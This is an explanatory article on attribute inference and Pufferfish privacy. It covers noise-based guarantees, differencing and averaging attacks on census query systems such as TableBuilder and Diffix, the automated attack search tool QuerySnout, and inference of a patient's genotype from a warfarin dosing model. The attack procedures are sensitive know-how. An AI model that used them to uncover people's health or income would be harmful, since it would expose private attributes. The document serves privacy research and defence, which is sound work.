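# Attribute Inference from Query Answers and Model Outputs, and the Limits Set by Pufferfish Privacy

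## What a released answer can reveal about a secret

Attribute inference means working out a sensitive fact about a person, such as a diagnosis or a salary, by combining statistics or model outputs about a group with what one already knows about that person. Researchers in statistical privacy study how much such releases reveal and how a data holder can limit this, usually by adding random noise to the answers. Pufferfish privacy is a framework for stating those limits exactly. The data holder specifies which facts need protection and what an outsider might believe beforehand, and the framework gives a mathematical condition that the release must meet. The computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced it in *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy* (2012) and extended it in a journal article, *Pufferfish* (2014).

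### From a count to a guess about one person

Suppose a firm with twelve employees, including Bob, publishes only the number who have diabetes, which is four. A stranger who had put each employee's chance of having diabetes at 10% would now put Bob's at four in twelve, or 33%. Bob's colleague Carol knows that six of the others don't have diabetes, so the four cases must be among the remaining six people, and she would put Bob's chance at 67%. The office manager knows that exactly three of the other eleven have diabetes, and can therefore work out that Bob is the fourth.

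All three people read the same number, and their confidence ranges from 33% to certainty only because they already knew different things. A prediction from a model trained on the firm's health records would also be a released answer, and someone who knew Bob's age and job could use it the same way.

An outsider can infer some things about a person whether or not that person's record is in the data. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the example of Alice, whom an outsider knows to be a smoker. If a study finds that smoking and lung disease are correlated, the outsider concludes that Alice is at high risk, and would have concluded the same if she had never taken part. The conclusion relies on a fact about the population, which is what people run studies to learn, so no treatment of Alice's own record could prevent it.

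So an attack that guesses correctly has not necessarily extracted anything. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey that recasts attacks on trained models as games between an adversary and a challenger, score an attack against a baseline G, the success rate that the adversary could reach from prior knowledge alone:

advantage = (success rate − G) / (1 − G)

If 90% of people are free of a disease, then answering "healthy" every time is right 90% of the time. An attack that is right 92% of the time has an advantage of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, meaning it closes a fifth of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Reporting only the 92% would make the attack look much more effective than it is. According to the same survey, averages can also hide harm. An attack may do no better than a coin flip across a population and still do well against particular people, often the unusual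 ones.

An outsider may also want something other than Bob's diagnosis. In attribute inference, the adversary has part of a record and wants the missing part. In membership inference, the adversary already has the record, or at least knows the person, and wants to know whether that person's record was in the data. Membership can itself be sensitive, since being in a dataset of patients with an infectious disease means having been infected. In property inference, the adversary wants a fact about the whole dataset rather than an individual, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute or, in an example from Salem and colleagues, the testing environment that produced a malware classifier's training data. If the firm in the earlier example had wanted to conceal that a third of its staff are diabetic, the published count would have revealed it without any subtraction.

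These targets need separate treatment because a defence against one can do little against another. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says that differential privacy, the standard noise-based guarantee, puts an upper bound on the success of membership inference. It also says that several papers report negative results from using differential privacy against property inference.

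### Noise and differential privacy

A query f is a function that takes a dataset and returns a number, such as "how many people here have diabetes?" A mechanism M is the algorithm the data holder runs to produce the released answer. It is usually randomized, so the same dataset D can produce different outputs on different runs. Publishing the exact count is also a mechanism, but it protects Bob poorly.

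Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A)

The only randomness here comes from the mechanism. The inequality holds for neighbours in either order, so no output can be much more or less likely with Bob's record than without it. Authors disagree about whether "differ" means adding or removing a record or changing its contents. Dwork and colleagues show that moving from the add-or-remove version to the change version at most doubles ε.

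How much noise this takes depends on how far one person can move the exact answer. That distance is the sensitivity of the query:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbours D and D′

A count has sensitivity 1, since one person adds at most one to it. The standard recipe is to add Laplace noise, written Lap(b), a random number y with density

h(y) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|y| / b)

The Laplace noise Lap(b) has mean 0 and standard deviation √2 × b, about 1.4b. Dwork and colleagues prove that M(D) = f(D) + Lap(Δ/ε) satisfies ε-differential privacy. The density of an output t is proportional to e^(−|t − f(D)| / b) under D and to e^(−|t − f(D′)| / b) under D′. By the triangle inequality, the ratio of the two densities is at most e^(|f(D) − f(D′)| / b). This is at most e^(Δ/b) because |f(D) − f(D′)| is at most Δ, and setting b = Δ/ε makes the bound e^ε.

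Suppose the office manager now sees the count with Lap(1) noise added, which corresponds to ε = 1. The true count is 3 if Bob is healthy and 4 if he is ill. A published value of 4.6 is e^(−0.6) / e^(−1.6) = e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 4 as if it is 3. The same ratio holds for every output of 4 or more. Every output of 3 or less is e times as likely if the true count is 3, and an output of 3.5 is equally likely either way, so it gives no information about Bob. If Bob is ill, the output is 4 or more half the time, and about 18% of the time it is 3 or less, which is misleading evidence that he is healthy.

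The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 whether the count covers twelve people or twelve million. Noise of that size seriously distorts the firm's count but is negligible in a national statistic.

### Secrets, pairs and priors

The definition of differential privacy compares databases and doesn't mention beliefs. Working out what it means for a fact like "Bob has diabetes" takes a further argument, which depends on how Bob's record relates to everyone else's. Kifer and Machanavajjhala start with the fact instead. In their framework, someone who knows the data, not necessarily a privacy expert, specifies three things.

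One component of Pufferfish privacy is a set S of potential secrets. A secret is a statement about the data, true or false, such as "Bob's record is in the table" or "the query volume is between 1 and 5 million". It belongs in S if harm could come from an outsider learning that it is true or that it is false.

The set of discriminative pairs, S_pairs, contains pairs of secrets (s₁, s₂) that cannot both be true. The aim is that no adversary can distinguish a world where s₁ is true from one where s₂ is true. Both secrets may be false, so "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" can form a pair even if Bob has neither.

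The last component is the prior set Θ, called the data evolution scenarios in the original work. Each member θ is a probability distribution over possible datasets and represents one adversary's beliefs before the release. Θ could contain every distribution that draws all records independently from a common source. Those adversaries can disagree about how common cancer is, but they know nothing about particular people. A larger Θ lets each person's record have its own distribution, so it can include an adversary who knows that one person smokes and another does not. The largest Θ contains every distribution, including those in which one person's record carries information about another's.

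A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy for a given S, S_pairs and Θ if the following two inequalities hold for every possible output ω, every pair (s₁, s₂) in S_pairs, and every θ in Θ that gives both secrets a probability above zero:

P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ)

P(M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ)

For continuous outputs, densities replace probabilities. The adversary does not know the dataset, so "Data" is now a random variable, and these probabilities reflect both the mechanism's randomness and the adversary's uncertainty. Both secrets must have non-zero probability, which excludes adversaries who are already certain about the secret, since no mechanism can protect a secret from someone who knows it. Differential privacy is the special case in which adversaries treat people's records as independent.

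A privacy definition can fit the Pufferfish framework and still be unsafe. Kifer and Machanavajjhala point out that a careless designer can produce a bad definition by listing a single prior or by leaving out a reasonable one.

### What ε means for an adversary's beliefs

The inequalities run from secrets to outputs. An adversary reasons in the opposite direction, from an output they have seen to a secret they want, and Bayes' rule connects the two. For the first secret,

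P(s₁ | M(Data) = ω, θ) = P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) × P(s₁ | θ) / P(M(Data) = ω | θ)

and the same holds with s₂ in place of s₁. Dividing one equation by the other removes the common denominator P(M(Data) = ω | θ), which is convenient, since it is usually the hardest term to compute. What remains is

P(s₁ | ω, θ) / P(s₂ | ω, θ) = [P(ω | s₁, θ) / P(ω | s₂, θ)] × [P(s₁ | θ) / P(s₂ | θ)]

with ω short for "M(Data) = ω". On the left are the posterior odds, meaning how many times likelier s₁ looks than s₂ after the release. The last bracket holds the prior odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the odds ratio, which therefore equals the middle bracket, and the two Pufferfish inequalities confine that bracket to a fixed range:

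e^(−ε) ≤ posterior odds / prior odds ≤ e^ε

Every step is reversible, so this is an equivalent form of the definition. If an adversary initially thinks s₁ is α times as likely as s₂, then after seeing any output they will think it is between e^(−ε) × α and e^ε × α times as likely.

With ε = 1 and the pair "Bob has the disease" / "Bob does not", a released answer can multiply or divide an adversary's odds by at most e ≈ 2.718. An adversary who starts at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by e gives odds of 0.302 and a probability of 0.302/1.302, or 23.2%. Dividing by e gives odds of 0.041 and a probability of 3.9%. An adversary who starts at 50% has odds of 1 and can end anywhere between 26.9% and 73.1%. The office manager's noisy count can reach these limits. With a 10% prior, any published value of 4 or more raises the manager's probability to exactly the upper limit, 23.2%.

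The same arithmetic for other values of ε shows how quickly the protection fades:

| ε | Starting belief 1% | Starting belief 10% | Starting belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 9.1% to 10.9% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 2.7% | 3.9% to 23.2% | 26.9% to 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% to 60.0% | 0.07% to 94.3% | 0.7% to 99.3% |

At ε = 5, an adversary who initially thought there was a 1% chance that a person had the disease may come away thinking it more likely than not. Data holders do use values this large and larger. NIST cites the 2020 US census release, which used ε = 19.61. That value allows the odds to change by a factor of about 330 million, which rules out almost nothing. This is an upper limit, and the leakage in practice may be much smaller, but showing that requires evidence other than ε.

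### Choosing what to hide

The data holder's choice of pairs determines what the release may reveal. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give the example of a table that records at most one disease per person. If the data holder includes the pair ("Bob has cancer", "Bob has AIDS") but leaves out ("Bob is healthy", "Bob is not healthy"), the release may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has.

Suppose an adversary starts with an 80% probability that Bob is healthy, 15% that he has cancer and 5% that he has AIDS, and a mechanism then publishes, without any noise, that Bob is ill. The adversary's probabilities become 75% for cancer and 25% for AIDS. The odds of cancer against AIDS are still 3 to 1, so the odds ratio is 1 and the leakage, by this definition, is zero, even though the probability that Bob is ill has risen from 20% to 100%. Whether that is acceptable depends on Bob's circumstances,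 and a data holder who thinks it is not has to add a pair. Adding both (healthy, cancer) and (healthy, AIDS) would hide the illness too. Those two pairs alone would also partly protect which disease Bob has, but only at the level 2ε, because the odds of cancer against healthy and of healthy against AIDS can each shift by a factor of up to e^ε.

Hiding everything about a salary may reduce accuracy more than anyone will accept. Kifer and Machanavajjhala instead use pairs of adjacent bands, "Bob's salary is x ± 10,000" and "Bob's salary is x + 20,000, ± 10,000", for every x. An adversary then has trouble deciding whether Bob earns 40,000 to 60,000 or 60,000 to 80,000. Coarser facts are less protected, so an adversary might well learn that Bob is highly paid. The bands around 50,000 and 150,000 are five steps apart, so the odds between them can change by a factor of e^(5ε), or about 148 when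 ε = 1.

Protecting salary bands lets the company add less noise than differential privacy would require. Suppose it wants to publish the sum of all salaries, the prior set contains every distribution in which incomes are independent, and each band extends k either side of its centre. Two neighbouring bands together span 4k, so moving Bob from any point in one to any point in the other changes the sum by at most 4k, and Lap(4k/ε) noise is enough. With k = 10,000 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57,000, which shifts the published average for a thousand employees by around 57. Differential privacy would have to cover the largest possible salary. With a cap of one million, the noise on the sum would need a scale of one million, and with no cap, no finite amount would be enough. In exchange for the more accurate average, the company gives up any claim to hide Bob's salary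 beyond that ±10,000.

### Why a pair of secrets is not a pair of databases

Protecting a discriminative pair (s₁, s₂) does not require a mechanism to behave almost identically on every database in which s₁ holds and every database in which s₂ holds. Kifer and Machanavajjhala explain why that requirement would be too strict. Suppose s₁ is "Bob is in the table" and s₂ is "Bob is not in the table". One database includes Bob and has no cancer patients, while another lacks Bob and has 10,000. Behaving almost identically on both is more than Bob's privacy requires, and a mechanism that did so could never give a usable count of cancer patients.

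The Pufferfish inequalities compare averages. Written out in full, the left-hand side is

P(M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ) = Σ P(M(D) = ω) × P(Data = D | s₁, θ), summed over all databases D

so each database counts only as much as adversary θ believes in it, given s₁. Somebody who takes people's records to be independent has no reason to expect 10,000 extra cancer patients just because Bob is missing. For that adversary the other records average out in the same way on both sides, and whatever difference remains is due to Bob.

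Whether a cancer count reveals Bob's presence in the database depends on which distributions are in Θ. If Θ contains every conceivable distribution, one of them assigns all its probability to two databases, one with Bob and no cancer patients and the other with 10,000 cancer patients and no Bob. An adversary with that belief could infer Bob's presence from the count, so hiding his presence means hiding the count. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove more generally that when the secret pairs cover each person's presence and record value and Θ has no restrictions, the mechanism must make every two possible databases nearly indistinguishable. The result is "a total lack of utility", so publishing anything useful requires some assumption about adversaries.

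The framework can also yield differential privacy in a second way, which at first seems to conflict with the one that needs independent records. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) and *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) both define each secret as a statement about the entire database, "the data is exactly D", and pair it with the same statement about each neighbour of D. Θ may then contain any prior, because once an adversary supposes that the data is exactly D, there is no uncertainty left for a prior to describe. But a patient worried about a diagnosis cares about a secret like "Bob has cancer", which fixes only Bob's record. The other records can still vary with his in whatever way the adversary believes they do, so the prior matters a great deal. Kifer and Machanavajjhala complain that the search for the right notion of neighbouring databases often obscures what people are trying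 to protect, and the complaint seems fair here.

### Two axioms

A Pufferfish definition satisfies, for any choice of S, S_pairs and Θ, two consistency conditions that Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, propose for privacy definitions in general.

Under transformation invariance, if M satisfies a privacy definition and A is any algorithm that uses only M's output and randomness independent of the data and of M, then running M followed by A also satisfies the definition. An output that is safe to publish should also be safe to analyze. Pufferfish meets this requirement because the probability of a final result is a weighted sum of the probabilities of M's outputs, with the same weights under s₁ and s₂, so a factor of e^ε that holds for every term also holds for the sum. Kifer and Lin note that if encrypting a database counted as a privacy mechanism,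 then encrypting and decrypting it would count too, even though that simply publishes the database. The axiom covers further processing of a single output, but the guarantees for several separate outputs may not add up, as *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) shows.

Convexity means that if M₁ and M₂ both satisfy the definition, then so does the procedure that runs M₁ with probability p and M₂ otherwise. The proof again takes a weighted average of inequalities that already hold.

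The random choice between mechanisms must not depend on the data. Kifer and Lin state this condition, but the 2014 Pufferfish article omits it when repeating the axiom. A short blog post, *A quick observation on the provenance of randomness in privacy*, shows why the condition matters. Suppose M₁ returns an integer and M₂ returns the same integer as a text string. Both are equally private, since anyone can convert one output into the other. A dishonest employee of the data holder could set p, the probability of choosing M₁, to 1 if a man named Daniel is HIV-positive and to 0 if he is not. Each mechanism would still pass inspection on its own, but an outside accomplice could learn Daniel's status from the format of the reply.

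## Inferring one person's attribute from a database that answers queries

Statistics offices and companies often let outsiders study personal data without giving them the records. An analyst types a question such as "how many people over 60 in this district have diabetes?" and the system returns a number. The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers its census data this way through its TableBuilder tool. Someone using a query system can choose which counts to request, which makes it much easier to find out about Bob than it was for the office manager in the earlier example, who had only the one count that the firm chose to publish.

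### Two counts and a subtraction

The six people below come from an example in Asghar and Kaafar (2019), *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. The diabetes column is invented.

| Person | Suburb | Age | Gender | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redfern | 20–29 | M | no |
| 2 | Redfern | 20–29 | M | yes |
| 3 | Newtown | 30–39 | F | yes |
| 4 | Redfern | 20–29 | F | no |
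| 5 (Bob) | Surry Hills | 40–49 | M | yes |
| 6 | Darlinghurst | 70–79 | F | yes |

Suppose a neighbour knows that Bob is the only person in the data from Surry Hills. A count of people with diabetes in Surry Hills would reveal whether Bob has it, so the system returns 0 whenever the true count is below 3. The neighbour instead asks how many people in the data have diabetes (4) and how many people outside Surry Hills have diabetes (3). Neither answer is suppressed, and the difference of 1 shows that Bob has diabetes.

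A higher threshold doesn't help much. In a census the two answers might be 40,000 and 39,999, and the subtraction works just as well. The questions also don't look suspicious, because a researcher comparing suburbs might ask both.

### Noise, averaging and fixed noise

Suppose the system adds −1, 0 or 1 to each answer, chosen independently and with equal probability. The neighbour now learns little from a single subtraction, but can ask each question 100 times, average the answers and then subtract. The noise left in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the neighbour can almost certainly tell whether the true value is 0 or 1.

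The obvious fix is to add the same noise to a count every time. TableBuilder does this with the cell key method, described in *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023). Each record carries a pseudo-random number, and the system combines the numbers of everyone in a count to determine the noise. Two queries that select the same people therefore get the same noise, however the analyst words them.

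Asghar and Kaafar got around this by asking about different people whose counts add up to the same total. The four suburbs in the table can form two groups in seven ways, for example Redfern and Newtown against the other two. Each split gives two counts that sum to the total number of people with diabetes, and each count has its own noise. An attribute with m values allows 2^(m−1) − 1 splits, so twelve values allow 2,047. If the noise is a random whole number between −r and r, averaging over k splits and rounding gives the exact total with probability at least

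1 − 8r(r + 1) / (3k)

With r = 2 and k = 200, the guaranteed probability is 92%, and the actual probability is above 99.9%. Doing this once with Bob's suburb and once without it recovers even a count that the system suppressed.

Asghar and Kaafar ruled out testing the method on the real census for ethical reasons, so they used a synthetic dataset queried through the Bureau's algorithm. With r = 2 and 400 queries per value, they recovered all 107 counts for one attribute exactly, including six small counts that the system had replaced with zeros.

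A somewhat larger r delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the noise never exceeds c in size, the variance left after averaging t answers in this way is at most 4c²/t. The total stays uncertain only if c grows in proportion to √t, so with any fixed limit on the noise, enough queries will reveal the total. The Bureau told the researchers that it would cap queries per user, give unregistered users only highly aggregated data and monitor usage logs. The researchers welcomed tighter access but doubted that caps and audits would be enough. With r = 2, 100 queries are enough to remove the noise from most counts, and attack queries can look like ordinary research in the logs.

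### When the noise itself gives the answer away

Fixed noise also leaks information in a way that fresh noise doesn't. Suppose Bob is the only man in his forties from Surry Hills in a larger dataset, and an attacker compares two counts: men in their forties with diabetes, and men in their forties with diabetes who live outside Surry Hills. If Bob is healthy, both queries select the same people, so the noise is the same and the answers match. If he is ill, the groups differ by one person and each gets its own noise. With uniform whole-number noise from −2 to 2, the answers then match 4 times in 25, so there is an 84% chance that they will differ and reveal his illness. The statistician Yosef Rinott and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2018, and *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) was apparently the first paper to test it.

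Diffix, a commercial query system from the startup Aircloak, has a similar problem despite a more elaborate design. Its designers explain in *Diffix-Birch* (2018) that each condition in a question, such as "age = 37", adds two layers of noise. The static layer depends only on the condition and is meant to stop averaging. The dynamic layer also depends on which people the count includes and is meant to stop subtraction. Diffix also suppresses small counts, using a threshold that varies randomly around 4.

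Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used the dynamic layer to infer a person's attribute. They asked pairs of questions like the two about men in their forties and subtracted one answer from the other. If Bob lacks the attribute, most of the noise cancels, and the difference has mean 0 and variance 2. If he has it, the dynamic layers no longer match, and with five known attributes the difference has mean 1 and variance 12. A large difference in either direction is evidence that Bob has the attribute. Their second attack added redundant conditions, which leave the group unchanged but produce new noise. On four real datasets, it could target at least 93% of people and was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 queries per person.

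### QuerySnout and the automated search for attacks

Experts had to work out these attacks by studying one system at a time, which could take months. QuerySnout automated this work in 2022. It requires a copy of the query software, but doesn't require knowledge of how the software adds noise.

Creţu and colleagues assume the attacker knows five of the target's attributes and knows that the target is the only person in the data with those five values. The sixth attribute, which is sensitive and unknown to the attacker, is binary. They consider two levels of further knowledge. In the weaker setting, the attacker has a different dataset from a similar population. In the stronger one, called "exact-but-one", the attacker has the entire protected dataset except for the target's sensitive value.

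A candidate attack is a collection of 100 counting questions. For each known attribute, a question can require the target's value, exclude it or ignore the attribute, with the same options for the sensitive attribute. There are only 729 different questions but about 10^131 possible collections, too many to try. QuerySnout starts with 100 random collections and scores each one. It then keeps the best and fills the remaining places with slightly altered copies of collections, favouring those with high scores, for up to 200 rounds.

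QuerySnout scores a collection of questions by how well a classifier can guess the target's sensitive value from the 100 noisy answers. It builds 2,000 simulated datasets that contain the target, each with a randomly chosen sensitive value, and runs the questions on them through its own copy of the software. It then trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the value from the answers. The score is the classifier's accuracy on those 2,000 datasets or on another 1,000, whichever is lower. QuerySnout sends only the highest-scoring collection to the real system.

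The researchers also assigned everyone's sensitive value by coin flip. A guess from the target's age or job is then worthless, so chance is exactly 50% and anything above it must come from the answers. They tested Diffix, a simplified TableBuilder and a basic system with a suppression threshold and fresh noise, using three public datasets. Two hold US census and survey records, with income as the sensitive attribute, and the third covers car insurance customers. The accuracies for the first two systems were:

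| System and dataset | Best compared attack found by hand, similar data | QuerySnout, similar data | QuerySnout, exact-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix, Adult | 76.3% | 77.8% | 90.2% |
| Diffix, Census | 76.9% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Diffix, Insurance | 73.0% | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| TableBuilder, Adult | 76.1% | 84.5% | 98.1% |
| TableBuilder, Census | 78.1% | 85.5% | 96.6% |
| TableBuilder, Insurance | 56.9% | 85.4% | 98.8% |

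The comparison for Diffix slightly favors QuerySnout, because it used Gadotti and colleagues' first attack and not the stronger one with redundant conditions. Still, QuerySnout matched or beat the expert attacks it was compared with, without being told what to look for. The attacks it found mostly subtract one answer from another. Pairs of queries that differ only in whether they exclude the target accounted for at least 97% of its accuracy against both systems in the similar-data setting. A strict cap on queries would not have stopped it either, since ten queries were enough for 69.3% accuracy against Diffix on the Adult data.

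### Later attacks and defences

QuerySnout took hours per person, so it could be tested on only a sample of targets. Stevanoski, Creţu and de Montjoye (2024) made the search 18 times faster in *QueryCheetah* by improving a single collection of questions instead of a whole population of them. Accuracy against Diffix rose slightly, to between 80% and 83%. The speed also let them attack every unique person in the datasets. They found that accuracy varied by tens of percentage points from one person to another, so a test on 100 people could easily miss the most exposed.

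By then Diffix had extra defences that refused certain conditions on rare values and on columns that single people out. On the Adult data, these cut the accuracy of existing attacks from 80.3% to 72.7%. When Stevanoski and colleagues ran the search against the defended system, it found workarounds that raised accuracy to 74.7%. On the Insurance data the defences made little difference, lowering accuracy from 82.8% to about 81.5% with or without the new search. A later version, Diffix-Elm, forbids conditions altogether. This blocks all known attacks on Diffix, which rely on conditions, but also most of the questions an analyst would want to ask.

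Publishing a fixed set of tables prevents attackers from choosing the questions, but they may still be able to infer a person's attribute. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) describes an attack on counts of the kind the US Census Bureau publishes for small areas, using roughly one count for every four people. The attack first checks whether the counts leave only one possible value for the target. If more than one remains, a classifier trained on simulated datasets picks the more likely value. Given one person with the attribute and one without, the attack ranked them correctly 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. When the threshold was set to flag only 1 in 1,000 people wrongly, the attack identified 14% of those who had the attribute. Adding Laplace noise to each count made the attack less accurate but didn't stop it.

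Many agencies protect such tables by suppressing cells. The US Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, for instance, withholds a total if the second-largest firm in it could subtract its own figure and closely estimate the largest firm's. Further cells must then be withheld so that nobody can recover the first ones by arithmetic. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) points out that suppression protects only against people who add, subtract and rescale the published numbers. It can also fail because of data that others release. If Pennsylvania released extra figures about its own businesses, someone might be able to fill in withheld cells for businesses in New York.

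Language models that write and run database queries for their users are a new kind of interface with the same problem. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) warns that a series of individually legitimate requests to such a system can disclose something that no single request would. The Surry Hills subtraction works the same way, but here the user can ask the questions in plain English.

### What a formal bound adds

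In Pufferfish terms, the secret is "Bob has diabetes", and it forms a discriminative pair with "Bob does not have diabetes". The prior assigns probability 1 to Bob's presence in the data and to all his attributes except the diagnosis. For the exact-but-one attacker, it assigns probability 1/2 each to D₁, a database in which Bob has diabetes, and D₀, which is identical except that he does not. Each statement in the pair then leaves only one possible database, so averaging over databases has no effect. The Pufferfish condition becomes the differential privacy inequality for the neighbours D₁ and D₀, applied to the full list of answers the attacker receives.

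TableBuilder's noise cannot satisfy it for any ε. In the test with two questions, unequal answers have probability 84% under D₁ and zero under D₀, so no finite factor bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. Even one answer can reveal that Bob has diabetes. If the attacker knows that n other people have diabetes and the system adds at most 2, an answer of n + 3 is possible only if Bob has it too.

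Creţu and colleagues also attacked a system that does meet the condition. It adds Laplace noise and divides a total ε across all questions, so each answer gets noisier as the attacker asks more questions. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can raise it to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The researchers proved that the best strategy is to use all of ε on one question, how many people with diabetes match all of Bob's known attributes, and to guess that he has diabetes if the answer exceeds 0.5. Before the system rounds its answers, that guess is right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2).

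| Total ε | Limit for any mechanism with this ε | Best possible attack on this system | QuerySnout, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% | 63% to 64% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95.9% | 94% to 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% | 99% |

With a total budget of ε = 1, an attacker who asks the best question using a tenth of the budget gets an accuracy of 52.4%. Asking it ten times this way and averaging the answers is no better than asking once with the full budget. This limit depends on the data holder enforcing the total budget. Stevanoski and colleagues note that Amazon and LinkedIn have run services that reset the budget every month, which can void the guarantee in the long run.

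The same kind of limit applies to attacks that pick out only the most exposed people. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* explains that a test that wrongly flags a share α of people without the attribute can correctly flag at most e^ε × α of those with it. Mao and colleagues correctly flagged 14% of people with the attribute while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those without it. If the entire set of tables had satisfied the condition with ε = 1, no method could have correctly flagged more than 0.27% at the same rate of wrong flags.

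At ε = 5, the best possible attack on the Laplace system is right about 96% of the time. The data holder can calculate this limit before answering any queries and lower it by choosing a smaller ε. QuerySnout was right only about 78% of the time against Diffix on the Adult data, but this doesn't show that Diffix is safer, because 78% is only what one search had found by 2022, using 100 queries of a restricted kind. QueryCheetah exceeded that figure two years later.

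## Inferring a person's missing attribute from a trained model

Hospitals and researchers often publish a trained model while keeping the records behind it confidential. An outsider can't request counts from such a model, but can feed it made-up records and see what it predicts. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether this access was enough to infer a patient's genetic marker from a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

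### Guessing a gene from a dose

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, so an international consortium built a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from these genes, age, height, weight and other details. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted such a model to 2,644 of the consortium's patients and held back another 853 for testing.

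The attacker wants to know which VKORC1 variant a patient has: G/G, A/G or A/A. They know the dose that the patient settled on, along with some background details. They can run the model, and they know how large its errors tend to be. They also know how common each attribute value is among the patients, which medical studies usually publish. The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible record that fits the known details, trying all values of the unknown ones.
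2. Run each record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is higher if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real one.
4. Add up the weights for each variant and guess the variant with the largest total.

In symbols, the total for variant g is

Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d), summed over all candidate records x with variant g

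where y is the real dose and f(x) is the model's prediction. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x), and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of patients with the value xᵢ. Multiplying the shares treats the attributes as independent, because the attacker only knows how common each value is on its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36% of patients have G/G, 34% have A/G and 30% have A/A, and that the attacker knows everything else about one patient. For that patient, the model predicts 42 mg a week if the genotype is G/G, 32 mg if it is A/G and 22 mg if it is A/A. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, and the patient actually takes 24 mg a week. The attack then gives G/G a probability of 12%, A/G 40% and A/A 48%, so the attacker's best guess changes from G/G to A/A.

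In the real data, always guessing the most common variant of VKORC1 was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than a regression that Fredrikson and colleagues trained on the confidential data to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained regression did better.

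The attack also worked on patients whose records were not used to train the model. It was only 3 points more accurate on the 2,644 training patients than on the other 853, although a gap persisted when the researchers repeated the test with different splits of the data. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from a general link between dose and gene, which holds for warfarin patients whether or not they took part.

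### How much imputation achieves without the model

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by imputation, which means guessing a missing value from the rest of the record. An attacker with some similar records from elsewhere can do the same without using the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue that attackers using earlier attribute inference methods learned nothing from the model that they could not have learned by imputation.

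Those earlier attacks were black-box: the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Typically the attacker fills in the missing attribute with each possible value, sends each version of the record to the model, and uses the model's confidence to choose among them. On census data with race as the missing attribute, two attacks that relied on confidence alone were right 6% of the time. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. Combining imputation with the model's confidence raised this to only 83%.

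However, people with a rare value often have the most to lose, and an attacker may only want to identify a few of them with confidence. Jayaraman and Evans therefore gave the attacker 10,000 training records with the sensitive attribute missing. The attacker ranked the records by how likely each was to have a particular sensitive value. They scored the attack by the share of the top 100 records that had that value.

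They ran this test on two datasets they had assembled. Texas-100X holds 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and Census19 holds 1,676,013 records from a 2019 US census survey. From each they took 50,000 records and trained a small neural network. The Texas-100X model predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the Census19 model predicted whether a person earned over $90,000. The sensitive value was Hispanic ethnicity for the patients and Asian race for the census records. Picking 100 people at random would be correct about 28% of the time for the patients and about 6% for the census records.

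Jayaraman and Evans also varied how much the attacker knew about the population, supplying 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of people outside the training set. They added a white-box attack, in which the attacker can look inside the model. For the hospital data, this attacker takes the complete records, changes every non-Hispanic patient's ethnicity to Hispanic, and runs all the records through the network. Some neurons still respond more strongly to the patients who really are Hispanic. The attacker picks the ten neurons that best separate the two groups and uses their activity to score each target.

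The table shows the share of the top 100 that had the sensitive value. Both attacks on the model also use imputation, and a decision tree combines the two scores.

| Data and method | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Texas, black-box | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Texas, white-box | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Census, imputation alone | 91% | 25% | 55% |
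| Census, black-box | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| Census, white-box | 87% | 85% | 73% |

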